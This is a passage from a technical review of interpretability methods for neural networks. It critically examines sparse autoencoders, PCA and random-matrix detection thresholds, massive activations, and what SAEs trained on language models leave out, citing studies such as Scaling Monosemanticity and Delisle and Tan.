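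| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Latent directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Latent directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as the sentiment of a text. The causal editing score is higher when swapping latent values changes one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description which texts activate it. These predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the one whose directions stayed close to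 their random starting values.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence for this is good for probing accuracy, which fell by only 0.03 when all the directions were fixed at random. For causal editing, the evidence depends on the baseline. Fixing the directions at random lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.55, and only the baseline SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored about as well as the fully trained one.

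That SAE is less random than it sounds, because its latents only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, which let each one turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts at a right angle to a feature can turn towards it until their cosine is 0.6, an overlap (squared cosine) of 0.36. The overlap expected by chance is 1/2,304. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the permitted directions almost certainly do not include any given feature exactly, but the SAE could still contain a useful estimate of it. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, which limits the overlap in the same example to about 0.1, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

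Shi and colleagues add that the parts of these SAEs that were not held fixed still learned from the data. They also point to an experiment in which GPT-2 small had to identify the indirect object of a sentence. An SAE with fixed random directions was much less effective than trained SAEs at controlling the model's answers, so some tests can distinguish learned directions from random ones.

### From simulated activations to a network with an output

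Simulated activations don't feed into any later layers, so their features have no causal effects. Researchers can use these simulations to test whether an SAE recovers a rare feature, but not whether missing that feature matters causally. They also can't use them to test end-to-end SAEs, because training those depends on a network's output.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The loss gave each successive feature less weight. The network did not represent the ten features with the lowest weights, so no analysis of its activations could have found them. A TopK SAE with 128 latents recovered the directions of the other 22, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

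For two of the 22 features, the matching latent never became active when the feature was present. Each of these features lies on the same line as another feature that points the opposite way, and the latent responds only to that other feature. Bal calls the two features causally inert, which is somewhat misleading because the network uses their directions, and setting the latent's value can still steer the output. But monitoring the latent would never reveal when the feature is present, even though the dictionary contains the feature's direction almost exactly.

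### An easy and a hard feature

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features that mattered equally for the output. In the basic experiment, the input was a string of random bits, and the network had one output for an easy feature, the value of a particular input bit, and another for a hard feature, the parity of four other bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1). The remaining bits were irrelevant. The network had four hidden layers, the last with 64 units, and it learned to compute both features perfectly, including on new inputs.

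Lampinen and colleagues then found that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explains about 5%. Most of the variance due to the easy feature appeared while the network was learning the hard feature, long after it had mastered the easy one.

In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible effect. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still output the easy feature with perfect accuracy. Its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance unless they kept at least four components. Training the network on additional easy features moved the hard feature to lower-ranked components.

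To test whether the directions were causal, they steered the network along each feature's difference of means. This flipped the output for that feature on every input without affecting the other output, except when the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one. Its direction resembles direction B in the two-direction example, because it varies less but the output is more sensitive to it. The hard feature has a tenth of the variance of the easy one, so its two values lie about a third as far apart.

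The experiment shows that PCA can rank a causal direction too low, but it does not demonstrate a detection limit. With 4,096 training inputs for 64 dimensions, γ is about 0.016, so against a uniform background PCA would detect any direction with 12.5% more variance than the rest. The hard feature's direction is well above this threshold because it holds 5% of the variance, about three times the average of 1.6% per direction. An analyst would miss the feature only by stopping after the first two or three components, and more data would not change the order of the components.

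Supervised methods can inherit the same bias. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that depended equally on both features. When both were strongly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

### Why the hard feature gets less variance

One cause is that networks learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature alone and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more of the variance.

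Another cause of the gap is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To work out whether exactly one of two bits is 1, for example, it can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for each of the two combinations that qualify. The intermediate results add variance that comes from computing the hard feature but isn't explained by its final value. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance explained by all possible combinations of the four relevant bits. This alone did not close the gap, except in networks that had learned the hard feature first, where the hard feature in some cases accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one.

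Features present in 10% of the training inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to learning order, since a frequent feature affects more of the training updates. But some of the difference follows from the variance formula p(1 − p)a², by which a feature present 10% of the time adds only 36% as much variance as an equally strong feature present half the time.

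The variance a feature explained also depended on factors that have little to do with what the feature is for. In transformers, the architecture behind language models, features tended to explain more variance if the network had to output them earlier or if they had more possible values.

The preference for easy features is not universal. In one experiment the networks had to classify the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image, with colour the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained most of the variance. In ResNets, which have extra connections that let information skip layers, shape explained the most, even though they also learned colour first. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the skip connections strengthen features that combine information from a large area, but adding such connections to the networks that processed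 bits had no similar effect.

When the images contained three objects and the networks had to answer yes-or-no questions about them, the ResNets went back to favouring colour and texture over shape. So a network's complicated computations may not always be in its low-variance directions. Whether a feature ends up there depends on the architecture and the task in ways nobody can yet predict.

### Finding what the first analysis missed

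Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss in a follow-up, *Representation biases*, whether "bias" is the right word for these differences. The features do require different computations, and the differences in variance have real consequences, such as how large a change is needed to flip an output. They keep the word mainly because the differences bias researchers' conclusions. For example, under standard similarity measures, a network that computes both features looks very similar to one that computes only the easy feature and very different from one that computes only the hard feature.

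Ignoring variance and treating all directions equally would replace one bias with another, because most directions in a network don't matter for the output. The small network has only two outputs, and all but two of the 64 dimensions at its last hidden layer are irrelevant to them.

Interventions alone can also miss important directions, because researchers usually intervene on directions they have already found with PCA, regression or clustering. A successful intervention confirms that such a direction matters but doesn't show that there are no others. A strong intervention can even hide another mechanism by overwhelming its contribution to the output.

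Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of the system's behaviour and checking whether the known directions account for all of it. This is easy with the small network. It answers correctly about parity, but the first two principal components can't produce those answers, so something must be missing. One could even read the two relevant directions of the last hidden layer from the output weights, without any activations. Nobody has a complete list of behaviours for a language model, and a list based on testing would omit any unusual behaviour that has not yet shown up there.

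## Eigenvalue spectra of real language-model activations

In a small network, one can read the important directions from the output weights. Nobody knows how to do this for a language model, so some researchers look for them in the eigenvalues of recorded activations. They usually assume that activations resemble the spiked covariance model, which has a few features against a uniform background.

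Researchers record n activations, compute the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix, fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to the bulk of them, and count every eigenvalue above the law's upper edge, σ²(1 + √γ)², as signal. The difficult part is estimating the background variance σ², which is not known in advance. Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, starts from a quantile of the sample eigenvalues and finds that quantiles near the median work best. The median makes sense if only a few directions carry features, because the middle eigenvalue then belongs to the noise.

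### Hallucinations, jailbreaks and compression

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses the eigenvalue spectrum of activations to detect hallucinations while a model is still generating text. At each step, it takes the activations of the latest tokens, joined across several layers, and computes the eigenvalues of this small sample. It summarises the spectrum in 22 numbers, such as the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A recurrent network trained on labelled examples then uses these numbers to classify answers as factual or hallucinated. On seven models with one to seven billion parameters, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.94.

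For the hallucinated examples, the models answered questions unrelated to the passage they were given. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise a mismatch between question and passage.

Good detection also doesn't show that the spiked model fits. Windows of 25 to 50 tokens gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. With 30 tokens and the 4,096 dimensions of a typical 7B model, γ is 137 for a single layer, and each further layer raises it. The sample has at most 30 nonzero eigenvalues, which would fall between 114 and 161 times the background variance under pure noise. The Marchenko–Pastur law also doesn't allow for the correlation between neighbouring tokens. Ettori and colleagues argue that layer normalisation makes the coordinates of an activation roughly uncorrelated, but it rescales each token's activation separately and leaves correlations between coordinates in place.

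They also misstate the detection threshold by requiring a direction's true variance to exceed the upper edge of the noise. At γ = 137, this puts the threshold at 161 times the background variance instead of the correct 12.7 times. They hypothesize that a model's activations become more like noise when it hallucinates. Hallucinated sequences were closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law, but their leading eigenvalues had a larger sum, which is hard to reconcile with weaker spikes unless the total variance also rose.

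*EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik et al., 2025) uses the spectrum to defend vision-language models against images altered to provoke harmful answers. It projects each image's embedding onto the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and discards the rest. On 1,000 altered images paired with harmful requests, this cut the attack success rate of LLaVA-v1.5-7B from 65.7% to 24.4%. It also cut the rate by more than half on the other four models.

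Darabi and colleagues call the directions they keep "causal" because they assume that those with the largest eigenvalues have the most influence on the output, but their method includes no intervention to test this. The method scores each outlier direction's stability by how consistently a model trained on projections onto that direction reconstructs image features across subsets of the data. But it uses these scores only to set an eigenvalue cutoff, so it still keeps unstable directions with eigenvalues above the cutoff and discards stable ones below it. The fall in attack success shows that the filter removes much of what the attacks added, which could happen whether or not the discarded directions matter on ordinary inputs.

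The compression method RMT-KD uses the same idea, and Ettori describes it as preserving only the causal directions of the activations. It projects a layer onto the eigenvectors above the edge, retrains the smaller network to match the outputs of the previous version, and moves on to the next layer. On three language tasks, BERT-base (a 2018 language model with 768-dimensional activations) shrank by 80.9% while its accuracy rose by 1.8%. This doesn't show that the original network made no use of the discarded directions, because the retrained network may have learned to manage without them. To show that the outliers are special, one would also have to retrain a network that keeps the same number of other directions and compare the results.

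### How flat is the background?

*PRAC* (2026) describes one layer of a small LLaMA model, early in training, whose sorted eigenvalues drop from a few large values to a nearly flat tail. Most directions in that layer therefore have about the same variance. *PRAC* also warns that cutting off the tail slows training considerably, so even a flat tail is not necessarily useless.

Other measurements look less like the spiked model. Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, computed the spectrum of BERT-base from 64 examples each of two text classification tasks. The top eight of the 768 components held 38% of the variance on one task and 46% on the other, and the eigenvalues then declined with no sharp cutoff. With 64 examples there are only 63 nonzero eigenvalues, so the measurement gives little information about the tail. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random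 Feature Model* (2026) lists language-model representations among many kinds of data whose eigenvalues follow a power law, so that the j-th largest is proportional to j^(−α).

The usual procedure is misleading when the spectrum follows a power law. Suppose the background has 768 dimensions, the jth largest true variance is proportional to 1/j, and no signal has been added. With 100 samples per dimension and the median eigenvalue as σ², the edge lies at 1.21 times the median, and the procedure still counts about 317 directions as signal. With unlimited data, the edge falls to the median itself, and half of all directions count as signal.

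A better baseline would use the actual shape of the background. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) derives the sample spectrum that power-law data should produce. Seddik's model of averaged token embeddings also gives a law different from Marchenko–Pastur, because the vocabulary is finite. For GPT-2 small's dimension and vocabulary, with unlimited text, Seddik's formula gives noise eigenvalues up to 1.26 times the average noise variance, whereas the Marchenko–Pastur law would make them all equal to that average.

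### Massive activations

In many language models, a single direction holds nearly all the variance because a few coordinates on a few tokens have values far larger than the rest. These massive activations have little to do with the content of the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, which amplifies the first token's activation to hundreds or thousands of times that of other tokens.

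Massive activations help to create attention sinks. An attention head's weights over the tokens it can see must sum to 1, and when none of those tokens is relevant, the head tends to put the weight on a token such as the first. The massive activations mark that token. They seem hard to train away. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested models with 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the massive activations reappeared inside it.

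One such token per text is enough to dominate the covariance matrix. If the first of every 128 tokens has an activation 100 times as long as the others, always in the same direction, that direction has about 78 times as much variance as all other directions combined, by the variance formula p(1 − p)a².

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component (PC1) held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, using five million tokens per model. They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same activations and calculated how much of the remaining variance the SAEs explained.

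For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. These figures are consistent because the variance outside PC1 is only about 0.11% of the total, and a third of that is 0.04%. Since the SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, the usual score understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of 1/(1 − w), where w is PC1's share of the total variance.

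In Qwen, an average direction outside PC1 holds about 0.00003% of the variance, so an SAE could omit it without visibly changing the score. If one estimated σ² from the average eigenvalue instead of the median, PC1 would also raise the Marchenko–Pastur edge about 890-fold, and nearly all other directions would fall below it.

### What removing PC1 changed

PC1 also distorts which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. They also checked whether an SAE trained from a different random start had a latent with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). The table gives the results for five of the models and two kinds of SAE, TopK and the standard form, which penalizes the latents' values.

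| Model | PC1's share of variance | Understatement of the remaining error | Top 50 latents matched, TopK | Top 50 latents matched, standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 890× | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 33× | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 32× | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 28× | 10% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 3× | 90% | 95% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important TopK latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Runs learn different sets of latents because a TopK SAE can rebuild PC1 equally well, with the same loss, from one latent that points along it or from several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Deleting one latent from such a set breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions. In four models, deleting only the part of a latent's contribution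 that lies outside PC1 did 88–100% of the damage. A large ablation effect can therefore come from how an SAE divides up PC1.

Doubling the dictionary size in GPT-2 did not reduce the typical number of these partial latents, which stayed at 64. Penalizing the latents' values helped, because a partly aligned latent needs a larger value to contribute the same amount. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of matched top latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

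Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract each activation's projection on PC1, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the projection back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of matched top latents rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models, so most of it remained.

The remedy made interventions somewhat more successful. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five latents chosen from the top 50. The success rate rose from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B, but reached only 7.1% in GPT-2 and 2.0% in Qwen. The accuracy of probes trained on a few latents hardly changed.

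PC1 does not dominate the variance in every layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, it holds only 11%. Leaving out the first token reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen, so this is not a reliable fix.

### Attention sinks as spikes

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, apply the spiked model to attention sinks. They compute covariances between token positions instead of between coordinates, so an eigenvector is a pattern over the 512 positions of a text. If many tokens attend to the same sink, their attention outputs contain multiples of the same vector, which should produce one large eigenvalue.

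One study examined a Qwen model with about a billion parameters on 16 texts. The leading eigenvector often lay largely within the patterns that attention sinks produce, far more than expected by chance. The model multiplies each attention output by learned gates with values between 0 and 1. After this gating, less of the variance lay above the Marchenko–Pastur edge, and the leading eigenvector was much less aligned with the sinks.

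In the spiked model, such a gate could push a spike below the detection threshold, so that its eigenvalue no longer separates from the bulk. Kim and colleagues prove this for a simplified gate that keeps some tokens and drops the others. They call the result "an idealized spectral reference" because a learned gate also makes the noise variance differ between directions. Their measurements show that the spikes shrink, as the theory suggests, but do not test where the threshold lies.

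Both studies indicate that the largest eigenvalues can reflect the mechanics of attention. The corresponding components can still be important, since Delisle and Tan had to add PC1 back to keep the sinks working. Components with large eigenvalues can also contain information about a task. In the best of their tasks, Subedi and colleagues found that the top eight components of BERT captured 84% of the variance between class means, compared with 1% for random directions, but the share varied widely across tasks.

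### Evidence from weights

The Marchenko–Pastur law is better justified for weight matrices than for activations, because weights start out as independent random numbers. Deviations from the law after training are therefore a sign of learning. It is less certain that the part of the spectrum that fits the law contains nothing learned. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) treats the split at the law's edge as a diagnostic and does not claim that everything below the edge is noise.

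In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Each singular value is the factor by which a matrix scales inputs along one direction. They found values both above and below the range expected for a random matrix, especially in the feed-forward layers. The corresponding directions had cosines above 0.5 with eigenvectors of the activation covariance, against about 0.1 by chance.

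They then divided the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups by size and set one group at a time to zero. In Pythia, removing the largest tenth did the most damage to the model's predictions. In the feed-forward matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

In BERT, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning on a question-answering task changed accuracy by no more than the variation between random seeds. Removing the smallest tenth after fine-tuning made accuracy drop sharply, and removing the largest tenth after fine-tuning reduced it almost to chance. Staats and colleagues infer that fine-tuning works largely through the small singular values, and they suggest that pruning a model after alignment training could undo the alignment. They did not test this on an aligned model.

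A small singular value means that the layer passes on little of its input along that direction, but the input may still vary a great deal along it. The layer may even have learned a small value to damp a direction with very high variance. The results therefore show that ranking by singular value can discard something useful, but they don't show that low-variance activations are important.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether the bulk is noise. They trained an image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all layers were trained. They then removed 80% of the total singular value mass from the first two layers of each network. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance. Its later layers had learned to depend on the random weights, so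 the network needed those weights even though their spectrum was perfectly Marchenko–Pastur.

### No direct test of the threshold

A direct test would start with a direction that interventions have shown to affect the output. It would then run PCA on increasing numbers of activations and check whether the principal components' overlap with that direction rises at the sample size the theory predicts from the measured background. No such test on a language model appears to have been published.

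Subedi and colleagues compared principal components from small samples of BERT activations with those from the full training set. The estimates were stable when examples far outnumbered dimensions, but deteriorated rapidly at around ten dimensions per example, or about 77 examples. Simulated data from a spiked model behaved similarly.

This supports the general prediction that PCA becomes unreliable when samples are scarce. But the experiment compared PCA's results with the top components of the full dataset, which are the easiest to find and don't necessarily affect the output. Subedi and colleagues also compared the curves with an upper bound on the error rather than the exact overlap formula, and they note that the point at which PCA deteriorates depends on the spectrum. In the simple spiked model, an overlap of 0.5 at ten dimensions per sample requires a direction with almost 13 times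 the background variance. A weak direction would need far more data, and the experiment does not show when PCA would find it.

The existing fits provide even less information about directions inside the bulk. A histogram that matches the Marchenko–Pastur law does not rule out a hidden feature, because one direction in 4,096 barely changes its shape. A stable spectrum does not rule one out either. *NerVE* (2026) reports that the spectral entropy of GPT-2's feed-forward activations, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread, changed by less than 2% when researchers used only a tenth of the tokens. Such a summary can be accurate with far fewer tokens than are needed to estimate individual weak directions.

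Whether an eigenvalue lies inside the bulk also depends on sample size. If a direction has 1.5 times the variance of a uniform background, the usual procedure would classify it as noise at two samples per dimension and as signal at ten, although its effect on the output is the same.

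## What sparse autoencoders trained on language models leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can miss a feature because the sample is too small or because it has no latent available for that feature. Researchers can't list every feature that an SAE trained on a real model misses, but they can pick concepts that the model clearly represents and check which ones have a latent.

### Frequent concepts get latents first

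In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The model could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but in the largest SAE they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To look for a concept's latent, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt that mentioned the concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. This method could miss a concept's latent if it ranked sixth or lower. The reconstruction can also represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. In the paper's example, a latent for large non-capital cities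 and another for places in New York State could together specify New York City.

They then repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The rarer the concept, the larger the SAE had to be. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency of roughly

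f ≈ 1/N,

where N is the number of latents that ever fire. (The measured frequencies were slightly lower.) About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a test sample, which left 12 million, so its threshold was about one mention in 12 million tokens. For a concept ten times rarer, the relation calls for about 120 million working latents. If 65% again never fired, the SAE would need some 340 million in total.

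This extrapolates from only three SAEs, and the count of working latents is rough. The test sample had 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens, independently at each token, has a 43% chance of not firing in that sample and would then be counted as dead.

### Too few latents or too few examples?

The relation doesn't show whether the missing concepts lacked latents or training examples. In Templeton and colleagues' scaling analysis, the best use of a larger computing budget was to increase both the number of latents and the amount of text, so the two may have grown together. The SAEs' training text also resembled the model's, so the model may represent rare concepts less distinctly. Templeton and colleagues could not separate this effect from the SAEs' difficulty in learning those concepts.

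A rough calculation suggests that SAEs of this size were limited more by their number of latents than by the amount of training data. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4. If the threshold frequency were again one over the number of latents, a concept at the threshold would occur once in 16 million tokens, or about 2,500 times during training. Ten occurrences can be enough to find a strong feature, according to the pairwise calculation for sparse dictionaries.

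This could change as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for the loss to converge grows only as about the 0.65 power of the number of latents. A dictionary ten times larger would then train on 4.5 times as many tokens, and a concept at its new threshold would occur less than half as many times during training as one at the old threshold. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must break eventually, because tokens per latent would approach zero.

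Whether a feature gets its own latent depends on its strength as well as its frequency. A rare feature's latent reduces the squared error by about pa², where p is the feature's frequency and a is its strength, so a feature half as strong must occur four times as often for the same reduction. Templeton and colleagues tested concepts with unambiguous names, which a model probably represents strongly. A weak feature could well lack a latent at frequencies where almost every chemical element has one, even if the model's output depends heavily on that feature.

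### The error that remains

If SAEs missed only rare concepts, a larger dictionary should keep reducing the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that the error does fall as a power of the number of latents, but that the fit is much better with a constant added. For GPT-4 with 128 active latents per token, their coefficients give

error ≈ 2.1·n^(−0.22) + 0.18,

as a share of the variance. Going from 131,000 latents to 16.8 million cuts the error from 34% to 23%, but no dictionary in this formula gets below 18%. Since the fit uses SAEs trained until their loss converged, a shortage of text is an unlikely explanation for the constant.

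*The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes the constant term in the fitted curve as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given number of active latents. That is a strong claim to base on a curve fitted at one layer, because a term that falls very slowly would look almost the same over the measured range. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can barely compress.

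The remaining error worsens the model's predictions, whatever its source. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what SAE reconstruction error consists of. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, the activation's projection on that feature's direction stays in the error, and a linear regression on the activation can predict it. The same holds for a direction like B in the two-direction example, whose latent almost never fires. Errors from activating the wrong latents, or from features that are not single directions, are generally harder to predict this way.

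Regressions fitted on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and tested on another 97,000, predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) error, depending on the SAE. Part of this could be shrinkage, since the reconstructions were about 10% too short. But shrinkage can't explain all of it, because the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation. The squared length of the error was even more predictable, with 70–95% of its variance explained.

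In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part of the unexplained variance shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part remained a roughly constant share of the activation variance at a given sparsity. In other layers, the nonlinear part also declined somewhat. Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the nonlinear part by using a better search procedure to choose the latents for each activation, while keeping the same dictionary. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so a poor choice of latents does not seem to be its main cause.

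Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error, linear and nonlinear. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and descriptions of its latents were about five percentage points less accurate. They infer that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. Both differences support this inference, but they are small.

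When Engels and colleagues put either part of the error back into the model, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the part's size. The omitted variance therefore matters on average. We can infer little from this about any single direction, because a small direction with a disproportionate effect would not be noticeable in the total. They also did not vary the amount of training text, so we can't tell from their results how much of the linear part comes from a lack of examples.

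### Very many features, or features that are not directions

SAE reconstruction error falls slowly as the dictionary grows, and there are two possible explanations. The activations may contain an enormous number of rare features, which larger dictionaries will gradually learn. Or some features may be manifolds, meaning that their values fill a curve or surface in several dimensions instead of lying along one direction. An SAE can cover a circle, for example, with more and more latents that each respond to a shorter arc. Each added latent reduces the error a little, so the SAE may use the added latents for one common circle and never learn the rare features.

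Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this into a problem of allocating N latents. If every feature is a single direction and equally strong, the best allocation gives one latent to each of the N most frequent features. Now suppose that the i-th most frequent feature has a firing rate proportional to i^−(1+r), and that the error on a manifold falls as m^−s when m latents cover it. If s is larger than r, the number of features with at least one latent still grows in proportion to N. If s is smaller, it grows only as

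N^((1+s)/(1+r)).

With r = 0.5 and s = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most frequent feature was a manifold, yet an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Training on more text would not change this, because the allocation of latents already minimises the expected loss.

Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on the shape of the manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, s was about 0.05, and the error kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also differed in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's intensity varied, the error stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They consider this case more realistic and the best argument against the problem occurring in real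 SAEs. They also looked for tightly packed latents in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and found few with nearly identical neighbours.

The paper's estimate of r, about 0.5 to 0.7, is less convincing. It is based on the firing rates of latents in two of these SAEs, which fell with rank as i^−0.57 and i^−0.74. But the paper defines the decay exponent as 1 + r, so r would be between −0.43 and −0.26. A distribution this flat favours using latents to reach more features over using them to cover manifolds. This is weak evidence, though, because splitting a common manifold among many latents would itself flatten the distribution of firing rates.

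The results from Claude 3 Sonnet don't distinguish between the two explanations either. In this scaling model, the minimum frequency at which an SAE learns a feature falls as N^−(1+r) when SAEs keep finding features and as N^−(1+s) when manifolds absorb the latents. Templeton and colleagues' threshold of about 1/N would fit either a small r or a small s. The error eventually goes to zero in both cases, so neither explanation accounts for a true constant like the one in Gao and colleagues' fit, which would require something else, such as dense noise.

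Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds absorb most of the latents added to a larger dictionary. In either case, a rare feature would lack a latent because of the dictionary's size or the training objective, but enlarging the dictionary is a much less efficient remedy if manifolds do absorb most of the new latents.

### Dictionaries trained on the same data

Another way to look for omissions is to train a second SAE and check whether it finds the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between runs. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a counterpart in another run. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

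Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, matched the latents one to one between runs, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. The two results are hard to compare because Song et al. used a smaller model and dictionary, averaged the similarities instead of counting matches, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement.

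They also found that agreement depends on how often a latent fires. The last column of the table is calculated from their firing rates and the size of the training set.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine with match | Firings in 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 50–1,200 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 1,200–27,000 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 27,000–600,000 |
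| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 600,000–13 million |
| above 26,700 | 33 | 0.96 | above 13 million |

A shortage of examples can't fully explain the disagreement between runs in the top row. Both runs trained on the same text, so they shared its sampling noise. If the text alone determined the dictionary, the runs would agree completely, even if both were wrong. They can disagree only if several dictionaries fit about equally well or if training stops short of the best one. A shortage of examples can contribute because rare latents get fewer updates during training.

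Song and colleagues attribute the pattern to limited capacity. They argue that frequent concepts get enough latents, but too few remain for all the rare ones, so which rare concepts are represented varies between runs. In their simulations, however, agreement between runs was also imperfect when latents were plentiful. With twice as many latents as true features, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs, because different latents could represent the same feature in each run.

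*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises another explanation, from a study by Gleb Gerasimov and others. According to that study, latents that differ between runs contribute little to the reconstruction and cluster in subspaces that do recur. This would be a failure of identification, which more text of the same kind would not necessarily fix.

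Agreement between sparse autoencoders is a poor test for omissions, because two that learn only the most frequent features will agree perfectly and miss the same rare ones.

### More text for the same dictionary

The most direct way to test for a shortage of samples is to keep the dictionary's size fixed and vary the amount of text, as two studies from late 2026 did.

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. In Gemma-2-2B, the reconstructions from the smaller training sets preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those from the full set, but most of the latents had no close match in the 500-million SAE. A close match required a cosine above 0.7 for both the direction a latent reads and the direction it writes. In the BatchTopK SAE, 2% of latents had a close match after 5 million activations, 17%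 after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For a standard SAE, the figures were 28%, 41% and 47%.

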